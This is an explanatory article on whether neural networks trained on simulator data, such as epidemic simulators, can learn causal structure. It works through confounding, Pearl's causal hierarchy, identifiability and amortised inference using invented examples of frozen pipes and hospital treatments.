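# Training machine learning models on simulator data to learn causal structure

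## What is simulator training data, and what would it mean to learn causes from it?

Most machine learning models learn from records of past events, such as sales, medical cases or epidemics. A model can also learn from a simulator, a program that generates possible histories of a system from rules and parameters that its developers specified. Some researchers who train models this way claim that simulated data, besides being easy to produce, can teach a model how the system works, so that its predictions stay correct when someone intervenes in the system or when conditions differ from anything on record.

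*Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a neural network that forecasts real diseases although it was trained on no real outbreaks. The University of Michigan, where the group works, advertises that the system learned from over 400 million simulated days. Every outbreak in the training set came from a program whose developers had specified how infection spreads, how long people stay infectious and what a school closure does. If the network learned those rules, it learned the developers' theory of causes, which may be wrong.

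### The basic terms

A mortgage calculator is a simple simulator. It contains a rule for interest, and anyone can change the rate and recalculate thirty years of payments. Historical records, also called observational data, describe events that happened without anyone running an experiment. For example, a homeowner's notebook might list, for each winter, whether the heating was on and whether the water pipes froze.

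*Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) uses frozen pipes to separate three kinds of question. A predictive question is whether the pipes will freeze again this winter. An interventional question is whether they will freeze if we keep the heat on, meaning that someone sets the heating from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. This is usually written do(heating = on). A counterfactual question is whether, in a particular past winter when the heat was off and the pipes froze, they would have frozen with the heat on.

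Some invented numbers show how an association that is useful for prediction can mislead about the effect of an intervention. Suppose half of all winters are cold, and the owner heats the house in 90% of cold winters but only 10% of mild ones. In a cold winter the pipes freeze 80% of the time without heating and 20% of the time with it. In a mild winter they never freeze. The notebook will then show frozen pipes in 18% of the heated winters and 8% of the unheated ones. A reader who treated this association as causal would wrongly conclude that heating makes pipes more likely to freeze.

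Cold weather is the confounder here, a variable that influences both the action and its outcome. The causal effect is the difference in outcome between two interventions. The pipes would freeze 10% of the time if the house were heated every winter and 40% of the time if it were never heated, so heating lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, give a medical example in which sex influences both weight and blood pressure, so an analyst who wants the effect of weight on blood pressure has to compare people of the same sex.

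A structural causal model (SCM) writes such a system as equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and some noise. The pipes need three:

- cold = U₁
- heating = f(cold, U₂)
- frozen = g(cold, heating, U₃)

The U terms represent everything the model doesn't explain. To carry out do(heating = on), we replace the equation for heating with the constant "on" and keep the other two equations unchanged, which is how Ibeling and Icard define an intervention. This removes the link from weather to heating, so the answer changes from the notebook's 18% to 10%.

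### Why a simulator is itself a causal model

Those three equations are a small program, and the same surgery works on a larger one, such as a research simulator. *Reservoir* (Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, 2026) released the simulator behind Mantis along with 500,000 simulated outbreaks. For each outbreak, the program first draws a structure and a set of parameters, which determine how infection spreads (between people, through a carrier such as a mosquito, or through the environment), how contagious the disease is, and how long immunity lasts. It then sorts the population into compartments such as susceptible, latent, infectious and recovered, and moves people between them at random, at rates that depend on the current state of the epidemic. Finally, an observation model turns the true infections into the figures a health agency would see, with under-reporting, delays and day-to-day noise.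 *Learning From Simulators* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) defines a simulator as this pairing of a mechanism with an observation model. The file keeps the true infection counts, which are unavailable for real outbreaks, beside the reported ones.

In Reservoir, closing schools multiplies the transmission rate by (1 − c). If we set c to zero and run the program again from the same starting population, the difference in deaths, averaged over many runs, is the effect of the closure in that simulated world. We can't make this comparison in reality. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a driver who turns left at a fork, arrives late for work and wishes she had gone right. A simulation can be run both ways, and each run serves as the counterfactual for the others as long as the initial population is unchanged.

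Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, define an intervention on any program as fixing the chosen variable, then running the program while ignoring every instruction that would overwrite it. Their later paper proves that a restricted class of simulation programs is equivalent to the class of computable SCMs, meaning that every model in either class has a counterpart in the other that yields the same probabilities under every computable intervention. One restriction is that the program must produce a result under every intervention. Arbitrary programs can fail to do this, since an edited program may run forever and no general procedure can tell in advance whether it will. An epidemic simulator that runs for a fixed number of days always stops, so a "what if" question about its variables has a computable answer.

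Timing can also produce behaviour that no SCM can reproduce. In an example from the 2018 paper, Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already doing so. Both look once, see nobody there and set off, so both end up helping. If Bea is instead forced to be on the way from the start, Cam sees her and stays home. In an SCM, if Alf's trouble brings both neighbours, then his trouble together with Bea's help must still bring Cam. Attaching a time to each variable removes the conflict. This is natural for an epidemic simulator that advances day by day, because the user asks about a closure from day 40 onwards rather than a closure with no date.

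Simulated data can still contain confounding. Reservoir can start interventions in scheduled or reactive mode. In scheduled mode, the program picks the start and duration at random, without regard to the epidemic, much as a randomised trial assigns treatment. In reactive mode, the measures begin a set number of days after new infections reach a threshold and end once infections fall to a lower threshold. Reactive outbreaks therefore carry the same misleading association as real history, in which governments close schools because cases are rising. Unlike with real history, a researcher can rerun a reactive outbreak with the closure switched off.

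All these answers are about the program. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) explains that telling correlation from causation is trivial inside the model, because the solver's equations are the causal equations, but the conclusion applies to the real case only as far as the model fits it. Reservoir's acknowledged omissions include behaviour that changes with perceived risk and the effects of full hospitals, so nobody in the simulation stays home out of fear as deaths rise. *Agent-Based Modeling in Public Health*, a review of simulations that track individual people, accordingly advises policy makers to use such experiments to see which approaches work best, not to estimate how many lives a policy would save.

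### Simulated data and copied data

People also use "synthetic data" for something quite different: new rows produced by a generative model that was fitted to historical records and imitates them. A model fitted to the homeowner's notebook would produce winters in which pipes freeze 18% of the time with heating and 8% without. Generating a million such winters would make these estimates very precise, but they would still support the wrong conclusion.

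Adding a column for the weather to the notebook would fix this case, but not every case, as a two-variable example from Ibeling and Icard shows. In one model, a coin flip sets X, and Y copies X. In the other, the coin flip sets Y, and X copies Y. Both produce the same table, with half the rows (0, 0) and half (1, 1). But if we force X to be 1, Y is always 1 in the first model and only half the time in the second. Even a generator that reproduces the table perfectly gives no basis for choosing between the two models. Someone writing a simulator has to choose, because the program needs a line of code that computes one variable from the other.

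People can also edit and rerun a fitted generator. Ibeling and Icard make this point about deep generative models, which users can steer by controlling the input without understanding what happens inside. But the result describes how the network happens to produce its output. For example, an image model might paint clouds and blue sky when asked for a cityscape but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, and that difference is not evidence about weather.

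Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation as Supervision*, compared training data from mechanistic simulations with training data from a neural network. They trained the network on real COVID-19 case data, then generated artificial outbreaks by starting it from real situations and repeatedly feeding its forecasts back in. A forecaster trained on those outbreaks had more than twice the error of one with the same architecture trained on mechanistic simulations. This result doesn't isolate the effect of causal knowledge, however. Some of the gap may come from narrower and poorer data, because the network was trained on only one disease and its errors could compound at each step. The comparison also didn't test how well either forecaster predicted the effects of interventions.

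### Where the practice came from

Influenza forecasting was an early application of training on simulator data. Wang, Chen and Marathe (2019), in *DEFSI*, trained a neural network on simulated epidemics with fine geographic detail, because real surveillance data were too coarse to support county-level forecasts. The network matched or beat existing methods for states and clearly beat them for counties. Wang, Chen and Marathe (2020), in *TDEFSI*, explicitly claimed that training on simulations lets the network capture "the underlying causal processes". They also reported that forecasting models generalised better when the simulations included interventions. They chose to train a network rather than use the simulator directly because a network produces forecasts faster and can take in other data sources, while a simulator tuned to past data may overfit it.

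Dudley and Eisenberg point to similar practices that already existed in other fields. In robotics, engineers train controllers in simulation and then deploy them on real machines ("sim2real"). In simulation-based inference, a network learns to infer from observations the parameters that could have produced them. The closest relative, in their view, is prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which train on many synthetic datasets and then take a whole new dataset as input and predict from it without retraining.

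*TabPFN* (2022) introduced the best-known PFN, which handles ordinary tables. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it learned from artificial classification problems, many of them generated by random SCMs. Given a new table with up to 1,000 training rows, it fills in the missing labels in under a second. Its training relies on a broad assumption about what causal systems tend to look like, not on a scientist's account of any real system. An overview, *TabPFN* (2025), reports that a later version was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The same network can also generate tables. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), it does so by approximating the joint distribution of the records it receives, so its output is copied data even though its training data came from causal models. Causal PFNs, a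 more recent variant, use this kind of training to estimate the effects of treatments.

### Three meanings of "learning causal structure"

Claims about these systems often run together abilities that need separate tests.

One ability is predicting the outcomes of interventions. A model has it if it returns 10% for do(heating = on) and 40% for do(heating = off), however it arrives at those numbers. Accurate forecasting doesn't prove that a model has this ability. In the Mantis paper, Dudley and colleagues distinguish forecasts, which project what will happen, without conditions, from scenarios, which project what would happen under a specified policy. Either kind of projection can look two weeks ahead or eight. Mantis's accuracy scores are for forecasts.

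Recovering the causal graph is a different task from estimating an effect. The graph is the set of arrows from causes to effects, such as cold → heating, cold → frozen and heating → frozen. It leaves out the sizes of the effects, so a model could get every arrow right and still misjudge how much good heating does. A model trained on randomised heating could also learn the correct effect without any representation of the weather. TabPFN outputs predictions for a column, never a graph. To test whether it encodes a graph internally, *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), from the University of Freiburg and Prior Labs, froze the network and trained a separate decoder to turn its internal representations into a graph. The decoded graphs were more accurate than those of several traditional methods, so the representations contained some causal information, but extracting it took an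 extra trained component.

The most ambitious meaning is that the model learns a mechanism that carries over to new conditions. If the house were moved to a town where nine winters in ten are cold, the equation for freezing would stay the same, but the right answers would become 18% with heating and 72% without. A model that had memorised 10% and 40% would be wrong on both, while one that had learned the equation would need only the new frequency of cold winters to get both right. Wang and colleagues had this sort of generalisation in mind, and Dudley and colleagues claim it for Mantis because it also forecast diseases with transmission routes that were absent from its training simulations. That evidence is suggestive at best, because epidemics with very different origins can produce curves of the same shape, and a network can extrapolate a shape without having learned what produces it.

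## Why can historical records leave causes undetermined?

The two coin-flip models of X and Y produced the same table but predicted different results when someone forces X to be 1. Ordinary historical records can be just as ambiguous.

### Two models behind the same records

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and the rest mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 30% of the time without treatment and 50% of the time with it. Mild patients recover 70% of the time without treatment and 90% of the time with it.

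| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

Treatment adds 20 percentage points in each group, yet across the whole hospital the treated patients do slightly worse, because 80% of them are severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated. Severity is a confounder here, as cold weather was in the example of the heated house.

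Now suppose the hospital recorded only treatment and outcome, leaving only the bottom row of the table. Another model fits that row equally well. In this model, severity affects neither treatment nor recovery, doctors choose half the patients for treatment by coin flip, and the treatment lowers recovery from 62% to 58%. On average, this also gives 290 treated patients who recover, 210 treated who don't, 310 untreated who recover and 190 untreated who don't.

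The two models imply different treatment policies for the hospital. If it treated everyone, recovery would be 70% in the first model and 58% in the rival. If it treated no one, recovery would be 50% in the first and 62% in the rival. Neither a statistician nor a neural network could tell from records of more patients which model is correct, because both models predict exactly the recorded 58% and 62%.

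Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of recorded data. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable under a set of assumptions if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent models that satisfy them. The effect of this treatment is not identifiable from treatment and outcome alone, since it is +20 points in one model and −4 in the other.

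The records do rule out some values of the treatment's effect. If the hospital had treated everyone, the 290 patients who recovered with treatment would still have recovered, and so would anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients. The recovery rate would therefore be between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, the rate with no treatment would be between 31% and 81%, so the effect is between −52 and +48 points. For any yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this calculation gives a range 100 points wide that includes zero, so without further assumptions such records cannot rule out that the treatment does nothing.

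### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three layers, which match the predictive, interventional and counterfactual questions about the frozen pipes. They showed that complete knowledge of one layer almost never determines the layer above it.

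For the step from records to interventions, the result has no exceptions. For any SCM, there is another with the same variables that produces identical records but predicts a different result for some intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on one another, the proof replaces all the links between them with one hidden factor that sets every variable directly. In the hospital example, this factor would be a patient "type" that fixes in advance both whether the doctor treats the patient and whether the patient recovers. The recovery rate would then be 60% whatever the hospital did, so this third model fits the same records with a treatment effect of exactly zero.

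If the variables are unrelated, the proof adds a dependence that never shows up in the records, so a lack of correlation doesn't prove that there is no effect. In the paper's example, separate coin flips decide who gets treatment and who recovers, so half the patients recover with or without it. In the rival model, the only patients treatment would save are those who never receive it. The records look the same, but treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

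Knowing the effects of interventions is almost never enough to determine counterfactuals. Exceptions exist, such as a system in which one variable copies another, but they have measure zero, meaning that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Even a complete set of perfect experiments will therefore usually leave open whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

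In another invented case from the paper, the layers give very different answers. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with hypertension, which in this example occurs only in people naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. About 90% of the patients who survived without the drug would have died with it. So the doctors were prescribing sensibly, but an official who treated everyone on the basis of their records would have caused many more deaths.

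The theorem covers models with no causal loops and finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. It allows hidden common causes and assumes that the analyst knows nothing about which variables influence which. It concerns each layer as a whole, so it guarantees only that at least one interventional question stays undetermined. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions under which records are enough.

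Using a more powerful model does not avoid the theorem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) studies SCMs whose equations are neural networks. It proves that every SCM has a neural counterpart that agrees with it on all three layers, and that the hierarchy theorem also applies to neural SCMs. A network flexible enough to represent the true hospital can also represent its rivals, and fitting the records gives no reason to prefer one over another.

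An analyst also cannot count on checking the assumptions against data. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved that any assumption strong enough to justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments in general is statistically unverifiable. This remains true when the analyst knows the time order of all the variables.

Recording more variables may not identify the cause either. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, discusses the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Smells, swamps and sewers did predict outbreaks, and cleaning them up often improved health, as the theory implied. Observers could have recorded many more cases and environmental features without being able to reject the theory, because germs and foul surroundings occurred together. Germ theory became compelling once new kinds of evidence separated the two. Gregor Mendel, by contrast,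 inferred hidden hereditary factors from visible traits such as seed colour. McCormick attributes his success to controlling which plants mated and testing a narrow set of hypotheses.

### Conditions that never occurred, and rules that change

Even complete records of the right variables contain nothing about situations that never arose. Suppose the hospital does record severity, but its doctors treat every severe case. The recovery rate of severe patients without treatment is then unknown and could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall recovery rate if nobody were treated could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. Treating everyone would still give 70%. The effect of treatment is therefore somewhere between −15 and +35 points, and more years of records from the same practice would not narrow the range.

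A model fitted to these records will still produce an estimate for untreated severe patients if someone requests one. The estimate depends on the assumptions the model uses to extrapolate, for example that severity lowers recovery by the same amount in both groups. McCormick argues that the problem gets worse as the number of recorded variables grows, because real cases cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Models that agree closely on those cases can differ sharply on other combinations.

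Past regularities can also stop holding because policy has changed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models had roughly the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policies, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x, kept θ fixed and ran the model forward. Lucas's objection was that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes their expectations, and so θ changes as well.

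His example of household spending uses a theory in which people spend a fraction k of what they regard as their long-run income, which they estimate from current and past income. They spend k(1 − βλ) of an extra dollar at once, where β reflects the weight they give to the future and λ is close to 1 when most changes in income have been temporary. For example, if k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, people spend about 22 cents of the dollar at once. If income changes become mostly permanent and λ falls to 0.2, they spend about 73 cents. An economist who had accurately measured the 22 cents and used it to predict the response under the new conditions would therefore predict far too little spending.

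This problem differs from confounding because it would remain even if the economists had estimated the old structure perfectly. Lucas explicitly based his case on the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept refitting them as the numbers drifted, which kept the next forecast accurate but gave no evidence about the results of a new policy. His main target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which some economists took to mean that permanent inflation would keep unemployment permanently lower.

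The models Lucas criticized were simulators, since users ran them forward under hypothetical policies. A simulator therefore avoids his criticism only if it also represents how people adjust. Reservoir leaves out people's reactions to risk, so it is open to the same objection.

### When records are enough

Records can identify causal effects when the right variables are in them or when something other than the patient's condition decided who got treatment. The simplest case is a measured confounder. If the hospital recorded severity, an analyst can compute recovery within each group and then average the groups according to their share of all patients:

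P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(no treatment)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%

The difference is 20 points, which is the true effect. The misleading 58% came from weighting the same two recovery rates by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of severe and mild cases among the treated.

Stith and colleagues list the assumptions behind this adjustment. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how each patient would fare with or without it (ignorability). Each kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity), which fails if doctors treat every severe case. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, as vaccination does, and "treatment" must mean the same thing for everyone. Ignorability is the weak point because no one can test it from the records. If doctors also tended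 to withhold treatment from frail patients and nobody recorded who was frail, part of the 20 points would reflect frailty.

A randomised trial removes the need for this assumption by replacing the doctors' decision rule with a coin flip. The coin flip is unrelated to anything about the patient, so severe cases make up about half of both the treated and untreated groups. The recovery rates then come out at 70% with treatment and 50% without, even if nobody measures severity. In a natural experiment, the randomisation happens without a researcher arranging it, for instance when a clinic with too few doses holds a lottery.

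Partly random treatment can be enough to identify the treatment's effect from historical records. Suppose that in some weeks a supply problem unrelated to the patients halves everyone's chance of treatment, so the share of patients treated falls from 50% to 25%. In the first hospital model, overall recovery falls from 60% to 55%. Dividing this 5-point drop by the 25-point drop in treatment gives the effect of treatment, which is a 20-point increase in the chance of recovery. This calculation doesn't require data on severity. In the rival model, where treatment does harm, recovery would rise to 61%, so these records are enough to tell the two models apart.

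The shortage serves as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. If the same supply problem also left the wards without antibiotics, the calculation would fail. The calculation gives exactly 20 points here because treatment helps both groups equally. When effects differ between patients, an instrument often narrows the average effect only to a range, which is called partial identification.

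Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help. As Ibeling and Icard note, analysts can learn the whole model from records alone if every relationship is linear, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, and no hidden factor influences two of the variables. The hierarchy theorem still applies, because these conditions are the extra knowledge it requires.

### Records of other people's experiments

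The limits above apply to records of events that nobody controlled. Many written records, such as scientific papers and repair logs, describe what happened when someone deliberately changed something. A model trained passively on them still receives information about interventions.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn how to experiment just by imitating an expert. Each task involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links every time. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used what it had found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. D never influenced E in the training examples, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on E in the tests. The trained network ran its own experiments, found the new link and used it,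 earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules based on correlation.

The network had learned a procedure for finding causes, but the procedure worked only if the network could intervene on the variables during the test rather than just observe them. The systems were also small, had no loops, and allowed few possible experiments.

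Explanations in the training data also helped. In another task, the rewarded object always had a unique shape, colour and texture, so the examples did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the three unique features no longer belonged to the same object, and likewise for texture. Whoever wrote the explanations had supplied the causal information missing from the examples. Similarly, a language model with 70 billion parameters, given four worked examples, could extend the strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in those examples, but only if they included explanations or reasoning.

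However, reading about experiments doesn't always lead a model to the correct causal structure. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models study fictional crystals governed by a hidden structural causal model and predict one crystal's frequency. They also scored each model's proposed causal graph from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and false arrows. With six variables and only records to study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases but scored only 0.47 on the graph. When it could also run experiments, it predicted correctly in 80% of cases and scored 0.80 on the graph. The researchers then gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, ready-made sequences of interventions on four-variable systems. Its predictions improved to 90% correct, but its graphs got worse.

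Training a model on such material can do more than supplying it only when the model is asked a question. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer on text in a made-up language describing 59,049 linear, four-variable structural causal models (SCMs). Some of the text reported noisy results of interventions, and some gave worked answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the training text included only intervention results. The transformer still answered counterfactual questions about them with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.2 for a baseline that always guessed the average. The researchers could also decode many of an SCM's coefficients from the transformer's internal activity. In a test case, when they altered that activity to represent a different coefficient, the transformer's answers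 changed to match.

This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the training text contained interventions and correct counterfactual answers, and every system belonged to one narrow family of linear equations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also generated the text with a program, from causal equations they had written themselves, so it wasn't a historical record in the ordinary sense.

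## How does training on simulated runs give a model causal information?

A simulator can show the results of interventions that nobody has carried out and give the true values of variables that nobody could measure. A network learns from these results and values only if they appear in the training examples, so even a correct simulator can produce a misleading training set.

### From simulated runs to a training set

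Dudley and Eisenberg set out the procedure in general terms. The program produces each training example in four steps:

1. It draws a setting, θ, from the simulator prior. The setting includes numbers, such as how fast a disease spreads, and choices of structure, such as whether people pass through a latent stage before they become infectious.
2. It runs the mechanism with that setting, which gives a complete history.
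3. It applies the observation model to the history. The result, x, is the incomplete and distorted version that an analyst would see.
4. It computes the label, y, which is the answer the network should learn to give for x.

The rest is ordinary supervised learning. The network makes a prediction from x, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring that prediction closer to y.

In *Simulation as Supervision*, Dudley and colleagues drew population sizes between 50,000 and 50 million and average infectious periods of about 3 to 10 days. They included a latent stage in 70% of runs and people without symptoms in half. In their observation model, they set reporting rates of 5–40% at the start of an outbreak and 25–85% later, then added delays, weekday effects and random noise.

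Suppose the simulator draws a transmission rate of 0.5 per day and a recovery rate of 0.2 per day for one run. In the simplest epidemic model, the ratio of the two, 2.5, is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. The network's input is only the reported cases. Its label could be next month's deaths, if the researchers want a forecaster, or R₀.

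### Why squared error leads to an average

Different settings can produce the same observed data. Suppose that among all the simulated outbreaks that match a certain case curve, 60% have an R₀ of 2 and 40% have an R₀ of 4. The network can't tell them apart, so it has to give one answer, a, for all of them. Its average squared error is

0.6(a − 2)² + 0.4(a − 4)²

which is smallest at a = 2.8, the average of the labels. The same holds for any input, so the best possible predictor under squared error is

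f*(x) = E[y | x]

or the average label over all simulated worlds that could have produced x, weighted by how often each of them does so. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal predictor. The weights are the same ones that Bayes' rule would give, since a setting counts for more if the prior makes it common and if it often generates data like x. Standard Bayesian methods repeat this calculation for every new outbreak. The network does the work once, during training, and then answers in a single pass, which is why Dudley and Eisenberg describe the method as amortised inference.

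The average can be a poor summary, as in the example, where no outbreak has an R₀ of 2.8. Researchers who want to see the spread can train the network to predict quantiles of R₀ instead, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

A real network has limited flexibility and a finite training set. Dudley and Eisenberg adapt a standard result from learning theory to show how far it can fall short. Let R(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f on new simulated data, and let f_N be the network with the lowest loss on N training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

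R(f_N) − R(f*) ≤ [min R(f) − R(f*)] + [4L·C_N + 6B√(log(2/δ) / 2N)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which measures how far the best network with the chosen architecture falls short of f*. The minimum is over all networks with that architecture. The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having only N examples. B is the largest possible loss, L limits how sharply the loss can change with the prediction, and C_N (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily networks of this architecture can fit random noise. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.08 for 10,000 examples and 0.008 for a million.

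A larger network usually lowers the approximation error but needs more examples to keep the estimation error down. A simulator makes this trade-off easier to manage, because generating more examples takes only computing time. If the architecture can approximate f* as closely as required and C_N shrinks to zero as N grows, the whole gap disappears. In practice some of it remains, because training rarely finds the network with the lowest loss.

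Dudley and Eisenberg checked the convergence on a toy system in which two hidden numbers control how two quantities grow or shrink over ten noisy steps. During training, the network's estimates of the hidden numbers moved towards those of a direct approximation to f*, which averaged 10,000 simulations, weighted by their similarity to the input. The network ended up more accurate than this approximation, which had errors of its own.

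All of this concerns performance on simulated data. If the simulator differs from reality, the bound on real-world error includes an extra term that more simulated data can't reduce.

### Quantities that no record contains

Nobody knows the true R₀ of a real outbreak, so real case curves can't be labelled with it to train a network. In a simulator, R₀ follows directly from the settings. Dudley and colleagues trained a network to estimate R₀ from short, noisy case curves. On simulated outbreaks, its average error was 18.6%, compared with 44.5% for fitting a simple epidemic model and 35.7% for a method based on the growth rate. The test somewhat favoured the network, because it was trained on simulated outbreaks with similar reporting problems.

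The network estimated an R₀ of 6.14 from New York City's reported cases between 20 February and 21 March 2020, while the growth-rate method gave 2.35. Early published estimates for the city ranged from 1.0 to 2.5, but later studies with more complete data put it above 5.

Even when the labels are correct, the input may not contain enough information to predict them. Dudley and Eisenberg require the target to be identifiable, just as a causal effect must be, so settings that produce the same distribution of data must share the same target value. In the simplest epidemic model, early cases grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.5 and 0.3 per day give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do rates of 0.3 and 0.1, but R₀ is about 1.7 in the first setting and 3 in the second. A network can therefore learn the growth rate from an early case curve but not R₀. If the two settings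 are equally common in training, its estimate of R₀ will be about 2.3, the average of the two.

The curves separate later in the outbreak because a higher R₀ means that more of the population gets infected, and a model can then learn R₀ from them. The New York data came mostly from early growth, so the estimate of 6.14 probably depends a good deal on the latent and infectious periods that the researchers chose to simulate.

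The label can also be the mechanism itself. Dudley and Eisenberg simulated 60,000 epidemics, half of them with a latent stage, and trained a network to identify which kind had produced a given curve. It misclassified about 4% of 12,000 new epidemics. The Akaike information criterion, a standard method that fits both models to the curve and penalises the one with more parameters, misclassified 9.2%. Here too the network had an advantage, because it had learned typical parameter values from the training set, while the standard method used only the curve being classified. The network could also choose only between these two mechanisms, so it would have assigned an epidemic with a third mechanism to one of them.

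In another test, Dudley and colleagues simulated information spreading through a network of 1,000 points, where each point that received it had a single 5% chance of passing it to each neighbour. They hid 20% of the points that the information had reached and trained a neural network to identify the source. It was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 58.8% for an earlier method, Rumor Center. The source was hidden in about a fifth of cases, so the network must sometimes have identified a source that didn't appear in its input.

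### A simulated hospital

These labels were facts about the simulated world. The effect of an intervention is harder to learn, because learning it depends on how the simulator assigns the intervention.

The hospital example from the previous section can be written as a short program. For each patient, the program flips a coin to set whether the illness is severe, assigns treatment or no treatment, and then draws the outcome using the recovery rate for that severity and treatment. The observation model then removes severity from the data. The network's input is whether the patient was treated, and its label is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Trained with squared error, the network learns the recovery rate among simulated patients with the same input.

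If the simulated doctors follow the historical policy and treat mostly severe cases, the network learns the misleading rates of 58% for treated patients and 62% for untreated ones. Treatment helps every kind of patient in the simulator, but the simulated records have the same confounding as the historical ones.

Changing one line of the simulator lets a coin flip decide who gets treated, as in a randomised trial. The network then learns 70% with treatment and 50% without, which is the true effect, even though it still never sees severity.

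A third design keeps the historical policy in the input and randomises only the treatment that produces the label. The program records what the doctor would have chosen, then assigns treatment by coin flip and records the outcome. The network receives both the doctor's choice and the treatment given. For patients whom the doctor would have treated, it learns a recovery rate of 58% with treatment and 38% without. For the others, it learns rates of 82% and 62%. The effect is 20 points in both groups, and the doctor's choice is now a clue to severity instead of a source of error. This design also suits a network that will later work with real records, since real doctors follow policies.

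A network trained on runs with randomised treatment learns the effect that the programmer wrote into the simulator. If the programmer had written the rival model from the previous section, the network would have learned that model's figures from randomised runs, 58% with treatment and 62% without.

A cautious programmer might include both models in the prior. Suppose a network is trained on equal numbers of hospitals from each model, and its input is a hospital's entire records, which omit severity. The records fit both models equally well, so the network outputs the average of the two models' rates, 64% with treatment and 56% without. The resulting effect of +8 points is wrong for both kinds of hospital. If the programmer had made hospitals from the first model nine times as common, the estimate would have been +17.6 points. More records from the hospital wouldn't change either estimate.

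*CIDER-FM* (2026) gives a similar example with two causal systems that have different arrows but generate identical observational data. If both systems are equally likely beforehand, the prediction remains an equal mixture of their two predictions, even with unlimited observational data. A randomised experiment on another variable in the system can tell the two systems apart without any intervention on the treatment of interest.

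Some programs called simulators are fitted to records and contain no causal rules for another model to learn. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) examined one that had learned to predict clinical trial results from a registry. The paper compared it with a second copy trained on the same trials without any details that identified the treatment, and found no evidence that knowing the treatment improved the predictions. Knowing the treatment did modestly improve the predictions of a leading language model that read the trial protocols.

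### What the training runs have to vary

The hospital has only one action and one hidden variable, whereas *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) tested simulated interventions on time series from thousands of randomly generated causal systems. It compared pairs of networks with the same capacity, one trained on data that included interventions and one on data without them, on predicting an outcome after an intervention. Where the confounder was among the recorded variables, the network trained with interventions got the direction of the effect right 78% of the time, and the other network 63%. Across three kinds of causal structure, the average advantage was 9 percentage points, and it was positive for every structure in all three training repetitions.

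Telling a model about the intervention at test time wasn't enough. Thumm and colleagues gave the intervention's value to two existing models that had been trained without interventions, TabPFN and the forecaster Chronos-2, and neither improved.

On a broader set of test systems, however, the network trained on interventions got the direction right 66% of the time, while simply predicting the outcome's past average scored 67%. On two other sets, with dynamics it had never seen in training, it did not do meaningfully better than its counterpart. So these networks had learned something about interventions, but not enough to be useful estimators.

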